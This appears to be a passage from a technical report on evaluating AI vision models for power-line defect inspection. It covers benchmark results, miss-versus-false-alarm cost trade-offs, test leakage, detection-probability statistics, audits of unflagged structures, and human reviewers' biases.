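The synthetic pictures closed most of the performance gap between training on 104 real photographs and training on 1,072. Wang and Wang estimate that adding them had the same effect as increasing the real data four to five times. The gain also appeared with a larger classifier and with two other pretrained models. Before the final selection step, F1 was 0.700 with two reference photographs and 0.652 with one. Batches made with identical settings ranged from 0.636 to 0.728, which is why the selection step was useful.

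The experiment's largest limitation is that every photograph shows a damaged insulator. The classifier learned to distinguish chips from discoloration, not damaged insulators from sound ones, so its F1 score does not measure how many broken insulators an inspection would miss. Wang and Wang suggest adding a separate detector that first checks whether anything is wrong, but they did not build or test one.

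The starting point was also very low. The classifier gives a separate yes or no for each of two kinds of damage. A program that always answered yes to both would have perfect recall and 50 percent precision, for an F1 of 0.667. The classifier trained on 104 real photographs scored only 0.615. One trained on just 48 scored 0.653, so the 0.615 may be unusually low by chance. Measured from 0.653, the gain shrinks from 0.124 to 0.086. That is still substantial, but each score averages only three training runs, and the number of synthetic pictures was chosen by its results on the test photographs.

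Wang and Wang trained on 104 real photographs, but they used another 152 to refine the written descriptions and choose the best version of each classifier. A utility with only 104 photographs of a defect would have to divide them between training and these other tasks.

The generated training pictures also leave out the small and unusual damage that an inspector is most likely to overlook. The description of shell damage specifies that about 30 to 70 percent of the rim is missing on affected discs, and one version excludes hairline damage. The selection step then favors pictures that resemble the average real example. Both choices make the pictures clearer, but they narrow the range of damage shown. A utility could include hairline cracks in its descriptions, but it would need photographs of real cracks to test whether the classifier had learned to find them.

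### Two few-shot tests on line equipment

Quan (2026), in *Multi-Modal Agents for Power Distribution Defect Detection*, gave general vision-language models, which take both pictures and text, a much broader task. The data were 26,803 photographs from three years of drone and field inspections, with 31 types of defect in their naturally uneven proportions. The models had to name the defect after receiving zero, one or five reference examples of each type. Results for five of the models were:

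| Model | No examples | One per type | Five per type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-27B | 0.03% | 33.4% | 44.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 0% | 39.9% | 40.7% |
| Step3 | 14.5% | 34.9% | 40.0% |
| GLM-4.5V | 4.5% | 32.9% | 37.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 0.3% | 1.3% | 1.3% |

For four of the five models, most of the improvement came from the first example. Some of that improvement may have come from learning which terms to use, because an answer counted only if it contained the exact name of the defect. An answer of "a chipped disc" would score zero if the label was "broken insulator". In a separate comparison using another model, DeepSeek-VL2, accuracy was 33.8 percent with written descriptions of five examples per type and 33.2 percent when the pictures were added. The pictures raised average recall across defect types from 41 to 46 percent, so they probably helped with some of the less common types.

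When Qwen3-VL-30B had five examples of each defect type, its recall averaged 61 percent across types, compared with 41 percent accuracy across all photographs. This suggests that it did worse on common defects than on rare ones. Having the same number of examples for every type may have removed the usual disadvantage of rare types, although a few types with very few photographs could also have raised the average. Still, the best model named fewer than half of the defects correctly, and Quan does not report how often the models flagged sound equipment as defective.

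The models graded severity correctly in 32 to 43 percent of cases overall, but in more than 90 percent of cases where they named the defect correctly. They could look up the grading standards, so recognizing the damage was the harder part. This supports training one detector on damage of every grade and applying the grading rules afterward.

In *Lightweight Multimodal LLM-Enabled Cost-Effective Defect Grading of Power Transmission Equipment*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used expert rules to make up for scarce examples. They fine-tuned a small vision-language model on 30 drone images per severity grade. For birds' nests, the rules are a short series of questions, such as whether straw hangs down and whether it has wrapped around the insulator. If straw has wrapped around the insulator, the grade is "Urgent." Given the correct grade for each training image, a commercial model wrote out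 the reasoning, which experts checked.

Wang and colleagues report that their model graded slightly more accurately than humans. But another program had already located the part in each image, and the model only had to grade a known type of problem. A nest is also easy to see and to describe with rules. The other two tasks, on clamps and corroded fittings, had no urgent grade. The method could help a utility with 30 examples of each grade to grade conductor damage that someone has already found, but the study does not show that a model can find the damage.

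### Defects no one has labeled

Most of these methods assume that someone has already named the defect. *A Comprehensive Survey for Real-World Industrial Defect Detection* (2025) calls this closed-set detection, as opposed to open-set detection, which looks for types of defect absent from the training data. If a closed-set classifier's only labels are "broken strands," "burn mark" and "sound," it has to give one of them to a new form of corrosion. Labeling the corrosion "sound" is the dangerous error, because the defect would be missed.

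The shipping locks left on some of PG&E's transformers show how a defect can go unlabeled. Inspectors did not have to tag these locks until 2026, so many may appear untagged in old photographs. Resampling, class weights and focal loss can't help, because there are no labeled examples to emphasize. Even an anomaly detector could fail if enough of its "sound" training photographs included a lock, because it would learn that locks are normal.

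With a vision-language model, an engineer can instead describe the shipping lock in words and ask the model to look for it. *Prior Availability in Industrial Visual Sim-to-Real* (2026) explains that this often works poorly because many defects are small changes in texture or are specific to one material, and broad descriptions may not match them well. A shipping lock is a distinct object, so it should be easier to describe than a faint crack in porcelain.

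Tests of older models support that caution. In *Seeing the Unseen* (2025), a model called AnomalyCLIP sorted 110 photographs of wind turbine blades into four classes without having been trained on blades. It classified 47 percent of the photographs correctly, but none of those showing environmental damage. CLIP, which AnomalyCLIP builds on, did worse than chance in Wang and Wang's experiment, where it chose between two kinds of damage for each photograph. Its F1 of 0.429 therefore means it was right 43 percent of the time.

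These results probably understate what the best current models can do. CLIP dates from 2021, and Quan tested only models that could run locally or met data-security rules, to avoid exposing private inspection photographs. A utility could test a newer model by choosing a familiar defect, such as broken tie wires, and removing every example and mention of it from the training data and instructions. The utility would then count how many broken tie wires and how many sound ones the model flagged as abnormal.

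Until a model does well on several such tests, it is better suited to suggesting new defects than to deciding that photographs show no defects. Southern California Edison's burn-mark system already uses a language model to propose unfamiliar marks for people to check. Each correct suggestion gives the utility its first labeled example of a defect not on its list.

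## Do test scores predict misses in the field?

A utility comparing inspection models usually starts with their scores on a set of labeled test images. A good score predicts few missed defects only if the test images resemble the utility's own, which they rarely do. In September 2026, Zhang and colleagues at a Sichuan research institute of the Chinese utility State Grid published ElecVQA-Bench, a test that shows this problem unusually clearly. They turned the InsPLAD photographs of Brazilian towers into 56,972 questions and gave them to several kinds of model.

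In the simplest task, the model receives a picture cut down to one component and answers that it is normal, defective or impossible to judge. The test set has 2,021 such pictures, 766 of them showing defects. Seven vision-language models answered without any training on the task, and three of them answered again after fine-tuning on other pictures from the same collection:

| Model | Balanced accuracy | Defects called normal | Sound parts called defective | Defects left unjudged |
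|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-2B | 42.0% | 0% | 70.1% | 20.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 44.7% | 1.0% | 60.3% | 22.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 57.8% | 8.9% | 31.8% | 20.9% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 66.5% | 64.5% | 1.0% | under 2% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 66.6% | 63.3% | 0.6% | 1.8% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 71.0% | 45.0% | 4.1% | under 9% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 74.3% | 39.8% | 2.1% | 4.8% |
| InternVL3.5-2B, tuned | 94.9% | 9.8% | 0.4% | 0% |
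| InternVL3.5-8B, tuned | 95.9% | 7.6% | 0.7% | 0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, tuned | 97.1% | 5.1% | 0.6% | 0% |

Among the untuned models, a higher balanced accuracy often came with more misses. InternVL3.5-8B scored nine points higher than Qwen2.5-VL-7B but called seven times as many defective parts normal. Balanced accuracy is one minus half the sum of the miss rate, the false alarm rate, and the abstention rates on defective and sound parts. A model can therefore miss more defects and keep the same score if its false alarm or abstention rates fall by the same amount.

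InternVL3.5-2B did not classify any defective part as normal, but it left a fifth of the defective parts unjudged. Staff would miss those defects if they treated unjudged pictures as cleared. If they instead reviewed every picture the model flagged or left unjudged, they would look at 96 percent of the sound parts, so the model would save almost no work.

After fine-tuning, the three models missed between 5 and 10 percent of defects. The two larger models had missed 63 and 40 percent before, but InternVL3.5-2B's miss rate rose from zero to 9.8 percent as its false alarms almost disappeared. Fine-tuning also stopped the models from answering "cannot judge", because that was never the correct answer in the training data. A utility that wants a model to send blurred photographs to a person would have to include blurred photographs labeled "cannot judge" in the training set.

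### Weighing misses against false alarms

Zhang and colleagues propose comparing models by expected cost instead. They measure every cost in false alarms, so a false alarm costs 1, a miss costs m and an abstention costs a. If D is the prevalence of defects, the expected cost per picture is:

D × (m × miss rate + a × abstention rate on defects) + (1 − D) × (false-alarm rate + a × abstention rate on sound parts)

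Setting a to zero removes the penalty for abstaining, so a model could reduce its measured penalty by abstaining on everything. Setting it to 1 penalizes sending a picture to a person as much as a false alarm, which is reasonable if someone reviews both.

Suppose a utility has to choose between the untuned InternVL3.5-2B, which raises many false alarms, and InternVL3.5-8B, which misses many defects. With free abstentions, their costs are equal when:

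m = [(1 − D) / D] × (0.701 − 0.006) / (0.633 − 0) ≈ 1.1 × (1 − D) / D

The smaller model is better if a miss costs more than this. The first factor depends on the number of sound parts per defective one, which is 1.6 in the test set and 99 at 1 percent prevalence. The second comes from the models' error rates and stays the same everywhere. The last row below uses the rate at which PG&E's aerial inspectors wrote A tags in 2025.

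| Prevalence | Break-even cost of a miss, free abstentions | Break-even cost, abstention costs the same as a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 37.9% (test set) | 1.8 | 2.7 |
| 10% | 9.9 | 13.7 |
| 1% | 109 | 148 |
| 0.23% (A tags) | 471 | 638 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that at realistic prevalence, the smaller model would not be preferable at any cost ratio they would defend as routine. That seems right for rust but not for damage that can start a fire. If one miss in 100,000 led to a fire like those SDG&E simulated, each miss would cost about $8,300 on average. If dismissing a false alarm takes $10 worth of a person's time, a miss costs as much as 830 false alarms, which is more than any value in the table.

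The same formula can compare the cost of a filter with that of having a person review everything. At 1 percent prevalence, the tuned Qwen3-VL-8B is cheaper than full review by a perfect reviewer as long as a miss costs less than about 1,900 times as much as a false alarm. The filter is therefore cheaper at a ratio of 830. But if one in 1,000 missed urgent defects leads to such a fire, as in the safety case example, the ratio is about 83,000 and full review is much cheaper. The choice depends more on how often missed defects start fires, which no utility has measured well, than on a few points of accuracy.

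### One utility year

Prevalence also determines how many flags are correct. Suppose a program inspects 266,810 structures in a year, as PG&E's aerial program did in the High Fire Threat District in 2025, and 2,755 of them have urgent defects, the number of A and X tags inspectors wrote. Suppose also that a model has a recall of 0.95 and a false-alarm rate of 15 percent, the figures for Edison's most sensitive burn-mark detectors.

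| | Model flags the structure | Model does not flag it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent defect | 2,617 | 138 | 2,755 |
| No urgent defect | 39,608 | 224,447 | 264,055 |
| Total | 42,225 | 224,585 | 266,810 |

The model would miss about 138 urgent defects and raise about 39,600 false alarms. If it missed both grades equally often, 31 of the missed defects would be A grade. Its precision would be 6 percent, compared with about 95 percent on test images like Edison's, most of which seem to have shown burn marks.

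This calculation is an illustration, not a forecast for either company. It applies the error rates of a burn-mark detector to leaking transformers and broken conductors, which that detector does not look for, and it treats each tag as a separate structure. Under these assumptions, each additional percentage point of recall would catch about 28 more urgent defects a year, and each additional point in the false-alarm rate would add about 2,600 unnecessary reviews.

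A false-alarm rate of 15 percent may be realistic even though the tuned Qwen3-VL-8B had a rate of only 0.6 percent, because that model judged one component at a time, in images that people had already cropped. If a pole had 20 components and the errors were independent, the model would falsely flag about 12 percent of sound poles. In the field, another program would first have to find the components.

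The count of 2,755 defects also includes only those inspectors found, so the true number is probably higher. During field visits, Filsinger Energy Partners saw conditions from the ground that PG&E's best aerial photograph of the same equipment did not show clearly, such as a worn service wire and exposed ground wires near the base of a pole. If inspectors missed one urgent defect in ten, the true number would be about 3,060, and the model would miss 153 if it detected the overlooked defects as well as the others. It would probably do worse on them, because it has the same photographs the inspectors had.

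### How nine pictures changed a result

ElecVQA-Bench also has a harder task, in which the model names the type of defect or answers that the part is good. The test set has 7,284 pictures in seven classes, and the main score is the average recall across the classes. This prevents the 6,518 pictures of good parts from dominating the score, but it gives the four pictures of peeling paint as much weight as those 6,518.

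Zhang and colleagues compared the tuned InternVL3.5-8B with Swin-T, an ordinary image classifier. InternVL recognized all four pictures of peeling paint and Swin-T recognized none, which shifted the gap between their scores 14.3 points in InternVL's favor. Swin-T recognized three of the five pictures of torn parts and InternVL recognized none, which shifted the gap 8.6 points back toward Swin-T. These nine pictures caused shifts totaling 22.9 points, while the final gap was only two points. Swin-T was also much better at finding missing insulator caps, a class with 136 test pictures, but this shifted the gap by less than three points.

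Zhang and colleagues' ranking of vision-language models and ordinary classifiers changed several times as they corrected their comparison. In an early version, with different test files and an older training setup, vision-language models led by 13 to 15 points on the simple normal-or-defective task. When both kinds of model were tested on the same 2,021 questions, the best of each scored 97.1 and 97.2 percent. On the harder task, the classifier ResNet-50 trailed the vision-language model InternVL3.5-8B by 20.5 points when given images 224 pixels wide, but led by 0.6 points when given images 672 pixels wide.

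Even retraining the same models could reverse their ranking, because training involves random choices, which are controlled by a number called a seed. In one test on 14 towers not in the training data, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 93.7, 95.2 and 83.7 percent with three seeds, while ResNet-50 stayed between 94.6 and 95.6. Qwen's low score came almost entirely from two mistakes among 5,536 pictures. Both were in a class that had only three pictures but counted for a sixth of the score.

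A utility should therefore ask a vendor how many defects of each type the model found and missed, over several training runs. A count such as "found 1 of 3 torn parts" shows that there is too little evidence to judge the model, which an average of 83.7 percent can hide.

### Photographs of the same tower

A drone takes many overlapping pictures of each structure. If some go into the training set and others into the test set, a model can score well on the test by recognizing a particular rusty bolt or patch of background. Engineers call this leakage, and it makes the test easier than field inspection, where the equipment is new to the model.

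Zhang and colleagues tried to prevent leakage by keeping related files together, but the file names did not reliably show which files were related. They found that 97.7 percent of test items in the simple task and 99.6 percent in the harder one shared a source photograph with at least one training item. The 5 percent miss rate of the best tuned model comes from this leaky test.

When the training and test sets shared towers, ResNet-50 failed to detect 1.6 percent of missing insulator caps and Qwen3-VL-8B failed to detect 0.8 percent. Both models were then retrained so that no tower appeared in both sets, and tested on nine towers. The miss rate for caps rose to 15.5 percent for ResNet-50 and 6.2 percent for Qwen. Neither model had missed a bird's nest before, but on the new towers ResNet-50 missed 38 percent of nests and Qwen missed 18 percent.

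Leakage may not explain the whole increase, because the two tests used different pictures. ResNet-50 averaged 95 percent recall across six classes on the other set of new towers, which had 14 towers, compared with about 70 percent on the set of nine. Results on unfamiliar towers thus depend heavily on which towers are tested. Nine or 14 towers are too few to represent a large grid, and all of these stand on one power line.

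Leakage between training and test data can account for nearly all of a score when there are few independent examples. *How Much Do RF Drone Benchmarks Overstate?* (2026) examined programs that identify drones by their radio signals, with only four recordings of each of two drone models. The programs scored 0.74 when pieces of the same recording appeared in both training and testing. The score fell to 0.46, no better than guessing, when the test used whole recordings absent from training.

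A utility can prevent most leakage by assigning whole structures, or preferably whole lines, to either training or testing. It also has to match structures across years, because drone photos of the same pole from 2023 and 2025 show much the same cracks.

### New regions, cameras and instructions

Even without leakage, test results apply only to conditions like those of the test. *Standard Practice for Probability of Detection Analysis for Hit/Miss Data*, which covers industrial inspection in general, limits a demonstrated detection rate to "a specific set of examination parameters." Organizations do not always repeat the test when those parameters change. According to NASA, its standard for spacecraft parts still relies on film tests from five decades ago for the flaw sizes that X-rays can reliably reveal, although X-ray equipment is now digital.

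A vision model's performance depends heavily on the number of pixels on the defect. When Zhang and colleagues lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's maximum image size to about 65,000 pixels, its average recall across the seven classes fell from 89 to 79 percent. Flying a drone farther from the pole or compressing its pictures could have a similar effect. Lighting also matters. Varanasi and Yang found that a model for outlining burned areas struggled when image conditions varied.

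Prevalence varies by region and inspection method. In 2025, PG&E's inspectors wrote A or X tags at a rate of 1.0 percent in aerial inspections of the High Fire Threat District, 0.4 percent in ground inspections there, and 1.9 percent in ground inspections elsewhere. Even if a model kept the same recall and false-alarm rate everywhere, its precision would differ between these programs.

Written instructions can matter even more than the camera. ElecVQA-Bench gives vision-language models a decision tree for judging each kind of component. Without the tree, both of the larger tuned models called practically every part good, and their average recall fell to 14 percent. This sensitivity lets a utility adapt such a model to a new inspection manual by editing text, but the utility then has to run the test again, since a badly worded edit could make the model miss nearly every defect.

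### How many defects a test needs

Suppose a utility wants to show that a model misses fewer than 1 percent of A-grade defects. If the true miss rate were exactly 1 percent, the chance of finding n independent defects without a miss would be 0.99ⁿ. For 95 percent confidence, this chance has to be no more than 5 percent:

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ log 0.05 / log 0.99 ≈ 298.1

The utility needs to test the model on 299 defects with no misses. A common shortcut, dividing 3 by the target miss rate, gives 300. PG&E's aerial inspectors wrote one A tag for every 430 inspections in the High Fire Threat District, so collecting 300 A-grade defects would take roughly 129,000 inspections. If the model misses one defect, the utility needs about 475 in all to support the same claim. If it misses two, the utility needs about 630, which is more than PG&E's aerial program finds in the district in a year.

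A good model can easily fail such a test. A model with a true miss rate of 0.5 percent, half the limit, has only a 22 percent chance of finding 299 defects in a row. A utility that wants to avoid rejecting models that meet its requirement should plan for a test larger than the minimum.

PG&E wouldn't have to wait for new inspections, because it already has photographs of the 621 A-grade defects it tagged there in 2025. But it could not also use those photographs for training. Because inspectors found all of these defects, the test would measure how well the model agrees with inspectors. And a test on 300 defects of all kinds would support only a claim about the model's average performance, so the model could still fail on a rare kind of damage.

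### Detection curves and the 29-out-of-29 rule

Recall also depends on how severe the test defects are. Suppose a model finds 60 percent of conductors with one or two broken strands and 99 percent of those with many. If 80 percent of the damaged conductors in the test set have many broken strands, the model's test recall is 91 percent. If only 30 percent of damaged conductors in the field do, its recall there is 72 percent.

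Engineers who test welds and aircraft parts without cutting them open avoid this problem by giving the chance of detection for each size of flaw. The result is a probability-of-detection curve. They give an inspector or a machine flaws of known size a, record each as a hit or a miss, and usually fit this equation, where p is the chance of detection:

log [p / (1 − p)] = b₀ + b₁ × a

If b₀ is −2 and b₁ is 0.1 per millimeter, the inspector finds half of the 20-millimeter cracks and 90 percent of the 42-millimeter ones. The flaw size with a 90 percent chance of detection, here 42 millimeters, is called a90. Because the curve is estimated from a limited number of flaws, engineers often use the upper 95 percent confidence bound on a90, called a90/95.

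*A Statistical Framework for Improved Automatic Flaw Detection in Nondestructive Evaluation Images* (2017) repeats a common saying in its field, that what matters is "the largest flaw we might miss." Evidence that a model never misses a conductor held by its last few strands is therefore more useful than an advertisement that it can detect a single frayed strand.

In *Evaluation of AI-based Visual Crack Detection in Steel Bridges*, Kompanets, Sherry and colleagues (2026) fitted such curves to a vision model. They tested it on 239 of their 6,163 bridge inspection photographs, the ones in which inspectors had marked the crack's length on the steel. For cracks shorter than 150 millimeters, the model did better than published estimates for human inspectors. This comparison held for one camera at distances of up to three meters, where a pixel covers about 0.4 millimeters. The model also did better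 at higher resolution. A utility could use a curve like this to decide how close a drone has to fly.

Inspectors had already found every crack in the test, so the model never had to find one that people had overlooked. The estimates of human performance came from other studies, which may have used cracks that were harder to find. The inspectors' marks also appear in the test pictures and may have helped the model locate the cracks. The study is better evidence for the method than for replacing inspectors.

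Size alone may not be enough, either. In *Model-Assisted Probability of Detection Studies for Image-Based Human Inspection*, Xia, Meeker and colleagues (2026) had five people each examine simulated X-ray images of welds twice. The images contained 105 cracks. Differences between the cracks affected detection more than differences between the inspectors did. Turning an easily visible tight crack by a few degrees could make it invisible. A frayed conductor may similarly be obvious against the sky but hard to see against branches, so a utility would need separate detection curves for different backgrounds.

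Fitting a probability of detection curve takes at least 40 to 60 flaws, according to NASA's *Guidebook for Limited Sample Probability of Detection (LS-POD) Demonstration* (Koshti, Parker and colleagues, 2021). The flaws should be close to the size at which detection becomes uncertain because, according to the crack growth reference AFGROW, adding many very large cracks does not make the curve more precise. A test set full of obvious defects, such as collapsed crossarms, would have the same weakness.

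NASA also accepts a simpler test for one flaw size. An inspector who finds 29 out of 29 flaws has shown a detection rate of at least 90 percent with 95 percent confidence, because an inspector with a 90 percent detection rate would find all 29 only 4.7 percent of the time (0.9²⁹). This is the same calculation as the one for 299 defects, with a less demanding target. It assumes that the trials are independent and that every flaw is equally easy to find. Twenty-nine photographs of the same broken strand would therefore count as one trial, and 29 assorted defects would not satisfy the rule because some would be easier to find than others. Generazio writes in *Directed Design of Experiments for Validating Probability of Detection Capability* that the definition of similar flaws "remains vague" and requires engineering judgment.

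The rule also needs a limit on false alarms, since a machine that flagged everything would pass. Koshti and colleagues use a limit of 1 percent in their examples. Generazio adds that larger flaws are not always easier to detect, so they need testing as well. This applies to vision models too, since a detector trained on damaged parts may miss a part that has fallen off completely, because there is nothing to put a box around.

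A detection rate of 90 percent would be a weak standard for a filter used in grid inspection. A single inspection at that level can reduce the chance of a catastrophic failure by only a factor of ten, according to Iowa State University's *Reliably Detected Flaw Size*. Spacecraft designers can accept this partly because dangerous flaws are rare. ASNT's *NASA Explores Data-Driven Approach to Risk-Informed NDE for Spaceflight Hardware* describes the risk as depending on whether a flaw exists, whether the inspection misses it and whether it grows until the part fails. PG&E's inspectors, by contrast, find hundreds of A-grade defects each year. A filter that just met the 90 percent standard would miss about 62 of the 621 found in 2025.

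### Checking what the model did not flag

No test before release can show how many defects a filter is missing now. The only direct way to find out is for people to examine a random sample of the structures it did not flag. Lawyers have the same problem when they use software to select which of a company's documents can go unread. They can check by reading a random sample of the discarded documents and counting the relevant ones, which ACEDS, an association of specialists in electronic evidence, calls an elusion test. The law firm Sidley describes a patent dispute over a portable fan in which the parties agreed to an order requiring one of them to run this test.

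In the utility year above, the model left 224,585 structures unflagged, and 138 of them, about one in 1,600, had urgent defects. Reviewing a random 3,000 of these unflagged structures would take about 120 working days at the pace of SDG&E's desktop reviewers and would turn up about two missed defects on average. If reviewers found none, the utility could be 95 percent confident that the model had missed no more than about 225, which would put its recall at 92 percent or higher. If they found two, the estimate would be 150 misses, but the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 18 to 540, and recall anywhere from 83 to 99 percent.

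To show a recall of 99 percent, reviewers would have to examine about 25,500 unflagged structures and find no urgent defects. That is only a ninth of the work the filter saves. A utility that skips the audit because it is too expensive cannot claim to know that its filter misses almost nothing.

Reviewers would find more missed defects to repair and add to the training set by concentrating on structures that scored just below the threshold. But this is a poor substitute for a random sample, because the model may have given some broken conductors a very low score, and reviewers would rarely check those.

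The audit should also cover structures the model flagged. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* warns that sampling only the discarded documents can overestimate recall, and recommends also sampling the reviewed ones. If a reviewer wrongly dismisses a flag, the defect stays on the pole but doesn't appear in a sample of unflagged structures.

An auditor who looks at the same photographs as the model can't find damage that the photographs don't show. Someone has to visit some of the poles to find it. In 2026, PG&E plans to test its aerial program as a whole with a double-blind comparison on 20,000 poles. Inspectors will look for A and B conditions in separate ground and aerial inspections, and a third party will compare the results. At 2025 find rates, aerial inspectors would record about 47 A tags and 250 B tags on that many poles, and ground inspectors may add others. If PG&E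 also ran its detection models on the aerial photographs, it could measure their misses against defects that people had found independently of those photographs.

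## Do human reviewers correct the model's mistakes?

Utilities often present human review as the safeguard against a vision model's errors. At SDG&E, for example, people confirm a model's finding before the utility sends a crew. This check can remove most false alarms, but it can't catch a defect the model missed in a photograph that nobody opens. Even when people open every photograph, they overlook rare defects more often than common ones, and they find fewer of the defects the model didn't mark than they would have found without it.

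### What a reviewer can change

Suppose a model flags an insulator as broken and suggests an E tag. A reviewer can reclassify this finding in several ways:

1. Confirm it, if the insulator is broken and E is the right grade.
2. Regrade it, for example to A if the insulator is about to drop the wire.
3. Relabel it, if the damage is real but is on the cutout next to the insulator.
4. Cancel it, if the "crack" is a shadow or the inspection manual doesn't call for any work.
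5. Send it to the field, if someone has to visit the pole to decide.

The utility can then add the corrected label to the training data, so the next version of the model learns from it. Julian Crespi of Ecodrones, which sells inspection software, told Commercial UAV News about a similar workflow in which models mark faults, experienced engineers assess them, and the results go into the utility's own records.

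In the earlier example of 1,000 poles, the model flagged 8 of the 10 defective poles and 99 sound ones. A perfect reviewer who checks those 107 poles would reject all 99 false alarms and confirm the 8 defects, but would miss the other two defects because nobody checks the 893 unflagged poles. The utility's records would then show 8 defects, all found by the model, so its recall would appear to be 100 percent when it is actually 80 percent.

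Retraining on these labels does not teach the model to find the defects it missed. If the utility adds only the 107 reviewed poles to the training data, the new labels correct 99 false alarms but no misses. If it also adds the 893 unflagged poles as sound, two of them are mislabeled, and training will push the model to miss such defects again. Each new version may raise fewer false alarms, and so have higher precision, while still missing the same kind of defect.

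### PG&E's cancelled tags

PG&E's tag reviews in 2025 give an idea of how often people change a finding. Human inspectors wrote the tags and human reviewers decided whether to cancel them, so the figures do not measure any model's false alarms. Three teams did the work, according to Filsinger Energy Partners, PG&E's outside safety monitor:

| Team's task | Tags reviewed | Tags cancelled | Share cancelled |
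|---|---|---|---|
| Systematic review of open tags | 178,551 | 29,365 | 16% |
| Review of cases raised from the field | 53,968 | 5,383 | 10% |
| Cleanup of duplicates and other backlogs | 36,183 | 2,561 | 7% |
| Total | 268,702 | 37,309 | 14% |

For 82 percent of the cancelled tags, the recorded reason was that no compelling condition or regulation required the work. For another 16 percent, a crew or another program had already done it.

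A cancellation doesn't prove that the inspector was wrong. More than half of the cancelled tags dated from 2022 and 2023, and PG&E has since revised its manual, including its rules on woodpecker damage. PG&E also has a financial incentive to cancel tags freely, which gives the monitor a reason to check the cancellations. PG&E estimated that the largest team's cancellations in areas of high fire risk avoided or postponed about $233 million of work.

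The monitor examined 33 urgent cancellations, one A tag and 32 B tags, from an early version of that team's records. Using drone photographs and work records, it accepted 30 of the decisions and asked PG&E about the other three. For two, PG&E showed that crews had done the work. In the third case, PG&E had cancelled a tag for replacing a pole because the job was supposedly complete, but it could find no record of the job. A crew checked and found the defect still there, so PG&E reopened the B tag.

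One wrong cancellation in 33 is an error rate of 3 percent, but with so few cases the true rate could be from well under 1 percent to about 16 percent. The mistake came from a false belief that the work was complete, so a better image model might not have prevented it.

The recorded reasons were less reliable than the decisions. PG&E attributed 14 of the 33 cancellations to the lack of a compelling condition, but the monitor attributed six of these to other causes. Three appeared to duplicate other tags, two appeared to be finished jobs, and one had become an F tag. The recorded reason hardly matters to a repair crew, but if all 14 cases were used to train a model as examples of sound equipment, up to six photographs of real defects could be mislabeled.

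The monitor also visited 30 poles with cancelled tags, many of them for woodpecker damage, and agreed with every cancellation. This was a fairly easy test, because woodpecker holes should be visible from both the ground and the air. E and F tags made up 93 percent of all cancellations, and the monitor's other checks provide little evidence about them.

Reviewers can also leave a grade too low. The monitor looked at 400 structures with open E tags and referred 19 to PG&E, which raised four to X and one to B. The monitor referred 14 of the 104 tags from 2019 and 2021, but only one of the 133 from 2023 or later. This suggests that most of the defects had worsened since the first inspection and that the original grades were reasonable. If PG&E uses these cases for training, it should attach a new grade only to a new photograph, since the one from 2019 may show only E-grade damage.

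### Why people miss rare defects

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues first measured it in an artificial baggage-screening task. When they reduced the share of images containing a target from 50 to 1 percent, the miss rate rose from 7 to 30 percent, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

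The effect also seems to occur among experts at work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, added 50 mammograms with known cancers and 50 without to the normal workload of 14 radiologists over nine months. This raised the share of cases with cancer only from about 0.3 to 1 percent, and none of the radiologists reported recognizing an added case. Later, six of them read all 100 in a laboratory, where half the cases showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30 percent of the cancers in the clinic and 12 percent in the laboratory. All six laboratory readers found the same 7 of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, so those 7 were clearly visible.

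The clinic and the laboratory differed in more than prevalence, so rarity may not explain the whole gap. But many other experiments show the same pattern. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 results from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people required much more evidence before reporting one, but their ability to tell targets from other objects did not reliably change. Professionals did not differ reliably from novices.

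The effect may be smaller among inspectors than in experiments. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when people were told after every image whether they had been right, and inspectors rarely get feedback that quickly. Smaller studies also reported larger effects, possibly because journals were less likely to publish weak results.

These findings are a reason for a utility not to press its inspectors to avoid cancelled tags. An inspector who reports only obvious damage will have few tags cancelled but will miss more real defects. Some cancellations are to be expected when inspectors report doubtful cases.

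PG&E's aerial inspectors wrote A tags for about 0.2 percent of structures in the High Fire Threat District, close to the normal rate of cancer in the radiologists' clinic. They wrote E tags at a rate of 22 percent, so they report damage far more often than radiologists do, but this may not keep them from overlooking urgent defects. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, and that one of them, adding common targets, did not help people find the rare ones.

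A model also changes how often a reviewer sees defects. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* warns that sorting mammograms with AI may subconsciously shift a radiologist's threshold for reporting cancer. In the utility year described earlier, 6 percent of flagged structures had urgent defects, compared with one in 1,600 of the unflagged ones. Someone who audits the unflagged photographs therefore rarely sees a defect, and people miss the most defects when defects are rare. If the auditor overlooks 30 percent of the defects in the sample, the utility will underestimate the filter's misses by 30 percent.

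### Following wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer despite evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews several medical experiments on this bias. In one, Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82 to 46 percent.

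The system was imaginary, it was wrong far more often than a real one would be, and no patient depended on the answers. The experiment therefore shows that experts can follow bad advice, but not how often they would do so at work. The effect of bad advice also depends on the type of task. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* found that false AI marks on brain scans strongly influenced inexperienced readers but did not change the ratings of very experienced ones.

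In grid inspection, failing to mark a defect is more dangerous than marking one that isn't there. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI marks. When the AI had missed a cancer, the readers' median recall was 71 percent without the marks and 39 percent with them. The study was small and used an unusually large share of AI errors, but it suggests people take an unmarked image as a sign that nothing is wrong.

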